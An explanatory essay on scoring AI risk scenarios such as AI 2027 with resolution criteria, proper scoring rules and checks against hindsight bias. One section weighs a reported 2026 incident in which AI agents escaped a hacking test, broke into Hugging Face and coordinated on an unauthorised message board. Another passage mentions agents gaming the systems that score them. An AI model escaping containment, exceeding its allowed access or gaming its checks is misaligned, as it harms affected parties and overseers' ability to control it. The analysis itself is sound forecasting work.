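# Turning AI risk scenarios into predictions that can be scored

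## What has to be settled before a story about the future can be scored?

Much of the thinking about risks from artificial intelligence takes the form of scenarios, which are connected stories about how the future might go, usually without stated probabilities. A scenario contains many claims, or single statements that could turn out true or false, and judging how good the scenario was requires checking those claims against events. Meteorologists, decision analysts and forecasters have built tools for this since the middle of the twentieth century, but the tools only work on claims stated in a certain form, and sentences in stories are rarely written that way.

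Suppose someone predicts that "by 2030, humanity will have lost control of AI." In December 2030, AI systems write nearly all software, set most prices and screen most job applicants, and nobody at the firms concerned can follow how they do it, but any government could still cut the power to any data centre on its territory. A reader who thinks control means directing what the systems do counts the prediction as true, while one who thinks it means being able to switch them off counts it as false. They agree about every fact, so more news won't settle their disagreement.

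Three kinds of story recur in writing about AI risk. In a collapse story, the institutions that keep a society running fail. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual accounts of AI risk, describes one version, in which AI wears down economic and political systems until they have little resilience left. In a takeoff story, AI systems become good at AI research, each generation speeds up work on the next, and capabilities advance too fast for the people who were supposed to be in charge to keep up. The best-known recent example is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025).

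Gradual disempowerment has no such dramatic moment. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures serve people largely because they need people's work, and that people will lose influence over them as AI takes over that work. They add that the economy might appear to thrive by traditional measures while this happens, which would make the story hard to check against the usual statistics.

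### The parts of a scorable prediction

Forecasting platforms have the same problem with the questions their users submit. The *FAQ* for Metaculus, one such platform, gives "When will the United States collapse?" as its example of a poor question and suggests asking instead what score the country will get in the Freedom in the World report for 2050. This isn't quite the same question, since a country could score badly on freedom without collapsing, but in 2050 everyone will be able to look up the answer.

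A prediction that anyone can score needs:

1. An observable event. "Losing control" is a verdict on events. An AI company trying and failing to shut down one of its own systems is an event.
2. A threshold. One system for an hour, or a thousand systems for a month? Stories nearly always leave this out.
3. A date. Stories do better here, and some have a date on every chapter. Even so, "by 2030" leaves it unclear whether 2030 itself counts, and Metaculus recommends "before" for that reason.
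4. A source that settles the matter, such as a named report, a court record or a price series. Narratives almost never have one, since the narrator simply tells the reader what happened.
5. A probability. Without one, a reader can't tell a writer's firm expectation from a detail that the plot needed.

The event, threshold, date and source together make up the resolution criteria, the written rules for declaring a claim true or false. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, because two careful people who read them differently are in effect predicting different things. Technical terms can be ambiguous too. Metaculus once asked when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition", and its administrators had to close the question without scoring anyone because researchers define ignition differently and disagree about which energy inputs and outputs to count.

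Carelessness is not the only reason writers leave these parts out. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an interview on the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland, one of the people behind *AI 2027*, says that vague statements are more likely to be true but that detailed ones are more useful to argue with, even when each is unlikely.

### The clairvoyance test

Decision analysts have a quick test for whether a claim is specific enough. They imagine a clairvoyant who can read every future newspaper and instrument, but who has no judgement and won't guess what the asker meant. The claim passes if the clairvoyant could say straight away whether it comes true.

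Stael von Holstein and Matheson (1978), in *A Manual for Encoding Probability Distributions*, try this on "the price of wheat in 1980". The clairvoyant would have to ask how much wheat, of what kind, on what date, at which exchange, and whether the asker wants the buying or the selling price. They offer instead the closing price of 10,000 bushels on June 30, 1980 at the Chicago Commodity Exchange. (Their improved version still doesn't mention the kind of wheat. Presumably the exchange's contract takes care of that, but it shows how easily a gap survives.)

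The sentence about losing control of AI fails because the clairvoyant would have to ask whose control, over which systems, and what losing it would look like. More technical-sounding claims fail too. The Unjournal, a group that organises public reviews of research, discusses the test in *‘Operationalizable’ questions*, where one example is whether an AI will exhibit a goal that its human makers did not supply. A clairvoyant with a log of everything the AI did would still have to ask what counts as a goal, and whether a side effect of training counts as "supplied".

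A question can pass the test and still not be worth asking. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls a question "misaligned" when it doesn't match what the asker cares about, which makes the forecasts less informative than the asker wanted. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, describes this as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Tetlock led the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The questions with clean answers tended to be about small things, like Spanish bond yields, while the people who cared about the answers wanted to know whether the eurozone would hold together. Anyone turning an AI scenario into claims will face the same trade-off repeatedly.

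### Scoring a probability

Suppose a claim has passed the test and a forecaster gives it an 80% chance. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability $p$ and the outcome $o$, where $o$ is 1 if the claim came true and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{Brier} = (p - o)^2$$

A forecaster who gives a claim an 80% chance scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ if it comes true and $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$ if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25 every time.

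The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. The same forecast earns $\ln 0.8 = -0.22$ if the claim comes true and $\ln 0.2 = -1.61$ if it doesn't. Here higher is better and zero is perfect. Some papers flip the sign, including *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), so readers need to check whether higher or lower is better in a published score. Waghmare and Ziegel note that Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the log score.

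The two rules differ most near certainty. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares a forecast of 99% with one of 99.9%. Under the log score, the 99.9% forecast scores 0.009 higher if right and 2.3 lower if wrong. Under the Brier score, the extra loss for being wrong is only about 0.02. A forecaster who says 100% and is wrong gets a log score of minus infinity, which no later forecast can make up for. This matters for AI risk, which is full of claims that one side thinks nearly certain and the other nearly impossible. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so it seems wise to pick the rule before the results come in.

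Both rules are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating exactly what they believe. The obvious alternative, in which the score is just the probability given to what happened, lacks this property. Metaculus illustrates this with the question of whether a fair die will land on six. The honest answer, about 17%, earns an average of 0.72, while an answer of 5% earns 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

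For the Brier score, a line of algebra shows why exaggeration doesn't pay. If a forecaster believes $q$ but reports $p$, the penalty they should expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The last term depends only on the belief, so the forecaster can't change it by reporting something else. The term $(p-q)^2$ is zero when the report equals the belief and positive otherwise. Someone who believes an event is 80% likely should expect a penalty of 0.16 for reporting 80% and 0.20 for reporting 100%.

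Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, complained that weather forecasters often found it easier to analyse the scoring system than the weather. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the general theory of strictly proper scoring rules, which they say encourage forecasters to be honest and to make careful assessments.

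All of this assumes that forecasters care about their score. At Tetlock's class, the political scientist Robert Axelrod objected that an analyst who says 95% and is right does fine, while one who says 100% and is right becomes the person everybody goes to. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman agreed that someone who believes 95% might do best to say 100%. People who write AI scenarios compete for attention too, and a proper scoring rule won't discourage them from overstating their confidence unless readers look at the scores.

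### Calibration and discrimination

A forecaster can be honest and accurate about their own uncertainty and still be of little use. Calibration means that, of all the things a forecaster calls 70% likely, about 70% happen. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the things that happen than to the things that don't. (Statisticians also call this "resolution", which has nothing to do with resolving a question.)

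Tetlock and Kahneman discuss a forecaster who only says 60% or 40%. If the 60% events happen 60% of the time and the 40% events happen 40% of the time, the forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts aren't very informative. Their average Brier score is 0.24, barely better than saying 50% for everything. An equally well-calibrated forecaster who says 90% and 10% averages 0.09.

In a real example from Brier's paper, it rained on three of ten forecast occasions. A forecaster who said 30% every time would have had perfect calibration and a score of 0.21. The actual forecasts scored about 0.10, because they were mostly high when it rained and low when it didn't. (Brier added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so his figures are twice as large, 0.42 and 0.19, on a scale from 0 to 2.) The Good Judgment Project's best forecasters beat the others on both calibration and discrimination,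 but according to Barbara Mellers, who worked on the project with Tetlock, their lead was much larger in discrimination.

Ten claims are too few to measure either skill. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who puts 80% on each of ten independent claims will see six or fewer come true about one time in eight. Claims from a single scenario aren't independent, since they depend on the same storyline and tend to fail together.

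### Comparing two stories

Scores measure how well a forecaster predicts. But to tell which of two stories is coming true, a reader needs the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable an observation is under one story than under the other.

Suppose there are only two possible stories, a fast takeoff and a slow loss of human influence, and a reader gives the takeoff a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4. The observation is that some leading AI company halves its human research staff before 2028 while its models keep improving as fast as before. This has a 30% chance under the takeoff story and a 10% chance under the slow one (all these numbers are invented), so the likelihood ratio is $0.30/0.10 = 3$. If it happens, the reader multiplies the odds by 3, gets 3 to 4, and should now give the takeoff about 43%. If no company has done this by the start of 2028, the ratio is $0.70/0.90$, or about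 0.78, and the takeoff drops to about 16%.

An observation that is likely under both stories, such as AI models doing better on programming tests next year, is weak evidence for either. If it has a 99% chance under one story and a 95% chance under the other, the ratio is 1.04, and a reader who gave the first story a 20% chance would raise that to 21%. A believer in the takeoff could list dozens of such successes without showing much, particularly if most of them reflect the same underlying trend.

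If each story's supporters had put their probability on record, their log scores would differ by $\ln 0.30 - \ln 0.10 = \ln 3 \approx 1.10$, which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. So comparing log scores on the same question is a way of weighing the stories against each other. Tetlock wanted to do this with newspaper columnists who disagreed about the nuclear agreement with Iran. He would ask how likely various events are if the pessimist is right and if the pessimist is wrong, and ideally get both camps to say beforehand how much each result would change their minds.

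### The most likely year and the median year

The year in the title of *AI 2027* was its authors' modal year for superhuman AI, the single most likely one, when they published. Their medians, the dates with half the probability before and half after, were somewhat later. Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to clarify this in November 2025, since a reader could easily take 2027 as the date by which they thought superhuman AI would more likely than not exist.

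For a technology that might come soon or might take decades, the most likely year of arrival (the mode) and the median year can be far apart. A forecaster might give 6% to 2026, 17% to 2027, 13% to 2028, 9% to 2029 and 7% to 2030, and spread the other 48% thinly over later years and "never". The mode is then 2027, but the median is 2030, when the running total first passes 50%. This forecaster could write a sincere story set in 2027 while believing there was a 77% chance that the technology would not arrive by the end of that year.

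If 2027 passes without the event, a critic who says the forecast failed has confused its mode with its median. The forecast gave this outcome a 77% chance, while a sceptic who gave the event only a 2% chance by then gave it 98%. The likelihood ratio is therefore $0.77/0.98$, or 0.79, which modestly favours the sceptic.

The same problem affects the plot as well as the date. Lifland told AXRP that the authors tried to avoid always choosing the most likely next step. If a very strange event has a 3% chance of happening each month, an author who always chooses the most likely step will write a story in which it never happens. Over three years, if the months are independent, that uneventful path has a probability of about 33%, while any particular path with the event in exactly one month has a probability of only about 1%. The uneventful path is therefore the most likely single path, but it is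 misleading because the chance of at least one such event is 67%. Lifland thinks the authors probably should have included more strange events, though each one would have given critics another improbable detail to point at.

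## Why do vague scenarios so often seem to come true?

A story without probabilities can't be given a Brier score, so readers mostly judge it by whether it seems to be coming true. That impression is unreliable partly because of post-hoc fitting, which means deciding what a scenario meant after seeing what happened. Selection also skews it, because striking events remind people of the story but nothing reminds them of the parts that didn't happen. A list of matches can therefore mislead even when every match is fair.

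### Deciding afterwards what the story meant

Post-hoc fitting starts with memory. Before President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union, the psychologists Fischhoff and Beyth (*I Knew It Would Happen*, 1974) asked students in Israel to give probabilities for 15 possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Some time after each trip, they asked the students, without warning, to recall the probabilities they had given and reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then marked which of the events they thought had happened.

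About three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they really had to the events they believed had happened. This hindsight bias appeared in 67% of students after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, though the groups were small, so the difference between those figures is less certain than the bias itself. The line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to their data implies that students who had originally given such an event a 20% chance typically remembered giving it about 61%.

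This made the past seem less surprising than it had been. Students reported that 10% of the events they had originally given no chance had happened. But hardly any of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance had happened. A student who looked back at the remembered forecasts would have seen little need to improve.

Knowing the outcome also changes how people read a text. The Center for the Study of Intelligence (1999), a research centre inside the CIA, describes an experiment in which people read a 150-word passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. Those who didn't know how it ended gave a British victory a 34% chance. Those who read an extra sentence saying that the British won put the chance at 57%. They also judged different facts in the passage to be relevant. Someone who rereads a scenario after the news has come in also knows the outcome, so a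 passing remark that resembles a headline can start to look like the scenario's main point.

Vague wording makes it easier for a scenario to seem to have come true. In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, the psychologist Forer (1949) gave 39 students a questionnaire, and a week later handed each of them a personality sketch with their name on it. Every sketch contained the same 13 statements, taken mostly from an astrology book, such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself." On a scale from 0 to 5, 34 of the 39 students gave the sketch a 4 or a 5.

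Sixteen students gave the sketch a perfect 5, but only two accepted all 13 statements, so at least 14 rated it perfect while rejecting or doubting part of it. The students' opinion of the questionnaire was not significantly related to how many statements they accepted. Forer concluded that overall verdicts are more misleading than verdicts on individual statements. Three weeks after he explained the trick, he asked the students what marks they had given, and half of the 16 who had given a 5 remembered giving a lower mark.

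Scenarios contain sentences of this kind too. In *AI 2027*, the US Defense Department integrates AI slowly because of bureaucracy and its procurement process, a description that would fit almost any technology in any decade. Forer also pointed out that contradictory theories can lead to the same prediction, so a correct prediction supports a theory only if rival theories led to a different one.

Even when a forecast has clearly failed, its author can reinterpret it. Tetlock studied political experts for two decades and collected the defences they used. Some said they had been almost right. Experts who had expected the Soviet Communist Party to stay in power, for example, could point to the coup of August 1991 and argue that more determined plotters would have saved it. Others said that only the timing was wrong, that an outside shock had intervened, or that the conditions for their forecast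 had never been met. Experts whose forecasts had succeeded were much less keen to say they had been almost wrong.

These defences are sometimes correct. If superhuman AI arrives in 2029, "only the timing was off" will be a fair description of *AI 2027*, particularly since its authors' median forecasts were already later than 2027. But a forecaster who uses this defence should say how late the event can be before the forecast counts as wrong, and should accept the same defence from a sceptic whose own forecast narrowly failed.

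### Striking events and quiet non-events

Selection can make a scenario seem accurate even when everyone reads its wording strictly. People tend to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a habit that psychologists call availability. A hacked company comes to mind more easily than a month in which no AI hacked anybody, because nobody reports the uneventful month. *AI 2027* describes 10,000 people protesting against AI in Washington in late 2026, and if that protest doesn't happen, newspapers won't report its absence.

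Fischhoff and Beyth found signs of the same gap. The bias was clear for events students thought had happened, but only 57% of students showed it for events they thought hadn't. One explanation they suggest is that people may not notice reports that something didn't happen. They quote the historian E. H. Carr, who called history largely a record of what people did, not of what they failed to do.

Suppose a scenario contains 20 loose claims, and in any plausible world each has a 30% chance of resembling some event closely enough for a friendly reader to count it as a hit. That reader should expect $20 \times 0.3 = 6$ hits. If the claims are independent, the chance of at least one hit is $1 - 0.7^{20}$, or more than 99.9%, and the chance of six or more is about 58%. An article describing six striking matches would therefore be a normal result even for a scenario with no foresight.

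A few small chances are enough to reach 30%. If a claim about "the leading AI company" has a 7% chance of fitting any particular company, and five companies could plausibly be the leader, the chance that it fits at least one is $1 - 0.93^5$, or about 30%.

Six hits out of 20 can even count against the scenario. If a scenario with real foresight would match half of its claims and one without it would match 30%, the probability of exactly six hits is about 3.7% with foresight and 19% without, a likelihood ratio of about 0.19. Ten hits would give a ratio of nearly 6 in the scenario's favour. Readers who see only the hits can't tell whether the scenario matched six claims out of 20 or six out of six.

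Real claims aren't independent. A single dramatic event might match five of them, while all 20 might go unmatched in a quiet year. The expected number of hits stays at six, but very high and very low counts become more common. So ten or twelve hits would be less impressive if most of them came from the same event than if they were independent.

### A forecaster rereads *AI 2027*

Staff at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, contributed to the timeline forecast behind *AI 2027*. They were the most conservative contributors, with a median of 2032 for an AI that could do any coding task the best engineers at a leading AI company can do, faster and more cheaply. FutureSearch published its *AI 2027 Update* in April 2026, a year after the scenario. The update's author had thought the story farfetched, but now found "an unnerving number of parallels" with the news.

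The comparison below lists the main parallels alongside what the scenario describes at that point. OpenBrain is the scenario's fictional leading AI company, and Agent-1 and Agent-2 are its models.

| *AI 2027* | The matched event | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025: training Agent-1 to code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker | April 2026: Anthropic reports that its Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, and puts this down to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy | Close |
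| January 2027: OpenBrain holds back Agent-2, and only an elite group knows its full capabilities | April 2026: Anthropic limits Mythos to about 40 organisations, but publishes an evaluation of what it can do | Half |
| Late 2026: the Defense Department quietly expands its contracts with OpenBrain | July 2025: Anthropic signs a $200 million contract with the Pentagon, which turns against the company seven months later | Close, then the reverse |
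| May 2027: OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners, political suspects and AI safety sympathisers | February 2026: the Defense Secretary labels Anthropic a "supply chain risk" | Stretched |
| August 2027: officials draw up plans to seize rival companies' data centres for OpenBrain under the Defense Production Act | Early 2026: the Pentagon threatens to use the Act to make Anthropic remove safeguards | Same law, different purpose |

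The hacking match is the best of these. The scenario gave a mechanism as well as an outcome, and Anthropic gave nearly the same explanation for Mythos. Mythos came a few months after the date in the story, which seems a small miss. FutureSearch expected slower progress because of research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention, and its reasoning gave no particular reason to expect an AI to find thousands of serious flaws by the following spring.

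The match with the sidelined employees is much weaker. In the scenario, a Defense Department contract requires security clearances for people who work on OpenBrain's models. Some employees lose their positions as a result, including safety sympathisers seen as potential whistleblowers. FutureSearch's shortened quotation of the passage leaves out the clearances. In reality, the government blacklisted a whole company for refusing its terms, and a federal judge then blocked the designation. The target, the motive and the party doing the sidelining all differ. The scenario's government is also drawing closer to its leading AI company at that point, whereas the real government was ordering federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

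The remaining similarity is the theme that people in power come to see concern about AI safety as a kind of disloyalty. FutureSearch reasonably argues that the political logic was the same, but nobody had written down in April 2025 that the passage was a prediction about political logic.

Kokotajlo and colleagues invented OpenBrain to avoid singling out a real company. That is understandable, but it makes matching easier because readers can choose which real company to compare with it, as in the five-company calculation. FutureSearch's retrospective treats Anthropic as OpenBrain when the subject is hacking or holding back a model. When the subject is Anthropic's falling-out with the government, the author notes that OpenAI, which expanded its own Pentagon contract, is more like the company in the story.

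Dates are flexible as well. The retrospective puts the line about defence contracts in the scenario's early 2026 chapter, although it belongs to late 2026. More importantly, three of the five passages in the table come from chapters set in 2027. In April 2026, a claim about 2027 could already count as a hit if something similar had happened early, but it couldn't yet count as a miss. So searching the whole scenario for matches a year after publication makes it look more accurate than it is.

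Meanwhile, the retrospective doesn't discuss several claims that were due. The scenario has OpenBrain making algorithmic progress 50% faster in early 2026 than it would without AI assistants, for instance. That number is harder to check than a headline, but it matters more to the plot than any defence contract, because the whole takeoff depends on it. (Formal grades of *AI 2027* do go through numbers like this one.)

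China plays a major part in *AI 2027*, and FutureSearch treats the scarcity of news from there as evidence against China having such a large role. Noting what hasn't happened is a good habit, but the scenario's Chinese government doesn't commit fully to the AI race until mid-2026, so that claim wasn't due yet.

FutureSearch asks readers to compare the texts for themselves rather than giving the scenario a score. It says a story's accuracy is hard to evaluate because there's no way to measure how many details were right or how close they came. There is a decent case for comparing the texts this way, since a qualitative resemblance can be evidence even if nobody has worked out a likelihood ratio for it. A strict grader would mark the line about sidelined employees false and learn nothing more from it. But someone who took the scenario seriously in April 2025 would probably have been less surprised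 by a political fight over AI safety than someone who expected the subject to stay technical.

The author also changed the forecast only modestly, from 2032 to 2031, and still thought it unlikely that a leading company would have widely deployed superhuman coders internally by March 2027. Kokotajlo and Lifland had just moved their own medians earlier by about a year and a half, but their main reasons were easier to dispute than a resemblance. They cited the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, which was doubling every four months instead of every five and a half, and how well coding agents performed in practice.

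FutureSearch's argument seems weakest in its choice of which story to credit. In 2025, its forecasters gave government intervention as one reason to expect *slower* progress. A government trying to cut off one of the leading AI companies fits that account fairly well too.

### How probable was the Hugging Face break-in?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack that lasted several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. Few events seem likely to remind more people of an AI takeover story.

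People drew very different conclusions from it:

- Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, found it "far more severe than I expected", in a post that Clark (2026), in *Import AI 471*, quotes. According to *Alone again facing the possibility of AI takeover*, Cotra also wrote that it felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating known from six months earlier.
- Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* calls it "the world's most predictable thing" and has trouble understanding anyone who changed their mind because of it.
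- Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, told AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test* that OpenAI had neglected basic engineering practices which would have prevented the incident, and that talk of autonomous machines lets the company avoid responsibility.

Some facts support Khlaaf's reading. OpenAI had prompted the model to "pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", and SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* reports that a flaw in the test environment gave the model internet access.

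To weigh the event, it helps to describe it without favouring any account: before the end of 2026, AI agents from a leading company escape from a test and break into another company's computers without anyone telling them to attack it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that this had a 30% chance if AI systems are becoming capable and hard to control, as in a takeover story, a 20% chance if they are capable tools used by careless companies, and a 2% chance if AI progress is stalling. A reader who gave each account a one-third chance beforehand would now give them about 58%, 38% and 4%.

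On these numbers, the break-in is strong evidence against stalling but only weak evidence for takeover over carelessness, with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The takeover and carelessness accounts can also both be true, which makes them even harder to separate with one event. Details such as the message board, or agents that seemed willing to sacrifice themselves for the group, may well deserve some weight. But every large incident has strange details, and raising the ratio by choosing the ones that fit after reading about them is post-hoc fitting again. Someone needed to say in advance that coordination between agents would be a sign of takeover rather than carelessness.

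Cotra and Astral Codex Ten both take the risk of takeover seriously, but one found the incident worse than expected and the other found it entirely predictable. They may have had different events in mind, since "some AI will hack somebody" is much more probable than a days-long campaign by hundreds of agents. Either way, the claim that "the takeover story predicted this" is too vague to score.

For some questions, the incident may provide no evidence. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher quoted by Astral Codex Ten, disputes the claim that it shows current alignment techniques don't work. He suspects that OpenAI hadn't applied any alignment training to some of the models involved. If he is right, the break-in was about equally likely whether or not such training works, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

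Sceptics can overreact too. The economist Tyler Cowen took the limited damage as a reason to worry less. Astral Codex Ten objects that this is like deciding a hurricane is harmless because its first cloud brought light rain. The comparison works if there is already good reason to think the danger will grow. Anyone who doubts this needs other evidence, because the first cloud looks much the same whether or not a hurricane follows.

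### Safeguards

Knowing about hindsight bias doesn't seem to be enough to overcome it. The Center for the Study of Intelligence reports that experimenters explained the bias to one group of subjects and told them to compensate for it, but the subjects still couldn't. The Center suggests a question that may help: "If the opposite outcome had occurred, would I have been surprised?" Anyone who calls the Hugging Face break-in predictable can ask whether a year without such an incident would have changed their view of AI. If it wouldn't have, they probably hadn't predicted very much.

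A better protection is to decide what the scenario claims before looking at the news. Someone goes through the scenario, writes down every claim that is due by a certain date, and decides what would count as a match and which real companies may stand in for the fictional ones. The essay *Hindsight bias* also recommends writing predictions down in advance, and quotes Fischhoff's later warning that hindsight subjects people's theories to "inordinately weak tests". If the scenario is already a year old, someone who hasn't followed the news closely could draw up the list.

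The list also lets readers count misses. Claims that aren't due yet should stay out of the count, even if they seem to have come true early. Otherwise, they could count as hits but not yet as misses.

Each hit then needs to be compared with what a sceptic's story predicted. Sceptics rarely write scenarios, which gives them an unfair advantage, since nobody can search their work for failures. But CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures* includes a rival scenario called "Plateau", in which AI runs into technical limits. In it, AI agents learn by 2026 to game the systems that check their work instead of mastering their tasks. A sympathetic reader could count the Hugging Face break-in as a hit for "Plateau", since the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, whom Clark also quotes, describes the agents as trying to reverse-engineer their scorer. Yet the skill that the agents showed counts heavily against the scenario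 as a whole.

This suggests using "Plateau" as a decoy. A grader would put it through exactly the same matching process as the other scenarios to see how many hits the process produces by itself. Personality readings have been tested in a similar way. Skepticality's *A Collection of Strange Beliefs, Amusing Deceptions, and Dangerous Delusions* describes a test by the psychologist Barry Beyerstein in which clients read anonymous sketches and try to pick out their own. If they do no better than chance, the sketches weren't specific to them.

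A grader would take 20 claims from *AI 2027* and 20 equally detailed ones from a decoy scenario, and spend the same time searching for matches to each. If *AI 2027* got eleven matches and the decoy got ten, the eleven would be almost no evidence of foresight. If the decoy got only four, the evidence would be stronger, because a gap at least that large in favour of *AI 2027* would arise by luck only about one time in 40 if both sets were equally easy to match and the claims were independent. The decoy has to be serious, because any scenario will look good next to a silly story. It would be hard to hide from the grader which scenario is famous.

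A quicker version is to reverse single lines. In *AI 2027*, the Defense Department works more and more closely with the leading AI company. In a decoy, the department could instead fall out with a leading AI company over safety and try to cut it off. The events of February 2026 would match that line better than they match anything in the original.

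## How is a passage of narrative turned into a claim that can be resolved?

To operationalise a passage is to restate it in terms of something that people can observe or measure. Most of the work lies in deciding what the writer meant, before anyone knows which meaning would make the writer look best. Here is an invented paragraph from a scenario that, let's say, came out in January 2027:

> It is a warm spring in 2029, and the claims floors are quiet. American home insurers, which have used AI for years, now let agents settle most claims without a person looking at them. Complaints climb every year. A third of the country's claims adjusters have lost their jobs because of the agents. In May, a Senate committee calls in the head of the largest insurer to explain. They no longer really understand the business.

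### From a paragraph to a list

The first step is to split the paragraph into statements that could be true or false separately. The sentence about adjusters contains at least two, since the jobs could disappear for some other reason. Splitting has no natural stopping point. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) point out that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits into a claim about each state, but someone could keep splitting until they reached "California exists". A workable rule is to stop splitting a statement when one part couldn't plausibly be true and another false. That gives nine statements here: the spring is warm, the offices are quiet, insurers have used AI for years, agents settle most claims, complaints climb every year, a third of adjusters have lost their jobs, the agents are the reason,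 senators question the head of the largest insurer in May, and "they" no longer understand the business.

Next, the extractor sets aside whatever isn't a prediction. The weather and the quiet offices are colour. Anyone could check the weather, but nothing in the story depends on it, and a mild April shouldn't earn the scenario a hit. Insurers had already used AI for years by January 2027, so that statement would be a free hit too. (Some statements that things will stay the same are real predictions. If the scenario had Congress passing no law on AI agents before 2029, that would belong on the list.)

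The last sentence fails for a different reason. In context, "they" could mean either the insurers or the senators. Metropolitansky and Larson built a program called Claimify that extracts claims from AI-written answers for fact-checking, and it drops any sentence that readers would probably interpret differently. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) includes a similar way to drop sentences. Someone grading a scenario should also publish the sentences they dropped. Otherwise a writer who makes five precise claims and forty vague ones looks the same as a writer who makes only the five precise ones.

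The extractor then labels each of the five remaining claims by type, because different types need different evidence. An event, like the hearing, needs a record that it happened. A level, like the share of claims that agents settle, needs a measurement, and a trend needs at least two measurements made in the same way. A causal claim needs some estimate of what would have happened without the supposed cause.

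After that come the observable, the threshold, the date and the source:

| Claim | Type | Counts as true if | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents settle most home claims | Level | Agents closed more than half of US home claims in April–June 2029 with no human decision | Best estimate of a panel of three people, named in advance |
| Complaints climb every year | Trend | State regulators recorded more home insurance complaints in 2027 than in 2026, and more in 2028 than in 2027 | National Association of Insurance Commissioners |
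| A third of adjusters have lost their jobs | Trend | Average employment of adjusters in 2029 is at least a third below 2026 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Senators question the head of the largest insurer | Event | The chief executive of the largest home insurer by 2028 premiums testifies about AI to a Senate committee, May 1–31, 2029 | The committee's hearing record |
| The agents are the reason for the job losses | Causal | The agents account for more than half of the fall | A comparison between insurers, described below |

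The panel is needed because no public statistic covers the share of claims that agents settle. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list that the funder Open Philanthropy commissioned, relies on a similar "resolution council" for questions that have no other source. The extractor could instead ask whether any large insurer says publicly that agents settle most of its claims. That would be easier to check, but the answer would depend partly on how open insurers are.

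The next step is to look for edge cases. A good way to find them is to apply Metropolitansky and Larson's suggestion that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict. For example, "The head of the largest insurer testifies to a Senate committee" needs the words "about AI", because testimony about hurricane premiums in May 2029 would make the claim true without them and false with them. The extractor also needs to decide what happens if the chief executive sends a deputy (false), if the chief executive appears by video (true), or if the Bureau merges adjusters with another occupation (annul). A hearing in June makes the claim false, though a second claim with a deadline at the end of 2029 would distinguish a wrong month from no hearing.

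*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) sets such limits in its forecast that an AI will play Pokémon, or a similarly hard video game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old. The forecast rules out special training for the game and any supporting software that gives the AI more help than Claude Plays Pokemon, an existing public experiment, does.

The extractor should also record the readings they rejected. "Most claims" could mean most by number or most by value, and agents might settle 80% of claims while handling only 30% of the money. The table uses number, which seems more natural. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, adopts the reading that a careful reader would have taken away at the time, "not the most defensible retreat available in hindsight." On that basis, it marks his forecast that open-source AI would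 fade as wrong, but notes that a narrower reading, on which only the very best models stay proprietary, remains true. Because the scorecard records both readings, anyone who prefers the narrower one can change the grade.

A second person then extracts claims from the same text without seeing the first list. Metropolitansky and Larson had three people judge only whether sentences contained a factual claim. Their agreement was 0.44 in the first practice round and 0.72 in the final round, after they had discussed their disagreements, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In the insurance paragraph, a second reader might reasonably keep "the claims floors are quiet" as a claim about empty offices.

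Finally, the extractors publish a dated list before any outcomes are known, and put later clarifications in a separate log. The list still lacks probabilities, which only the writer could supply.

### How criteria go wrong

*Best practices for question writing*, a guide for people who write technical forecasting questions, lists several common failures, the simplest of which is ambiguity. Ma (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, quotes a forecast that AI capabilities will be "quite scary" within six months to a year. The date is fairly clear, but people who were already scared will count the forecast as true whatever happens. The guide gives "AGI" as another example of an ambiguous term, and Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, thinks the term is becoming less useful.

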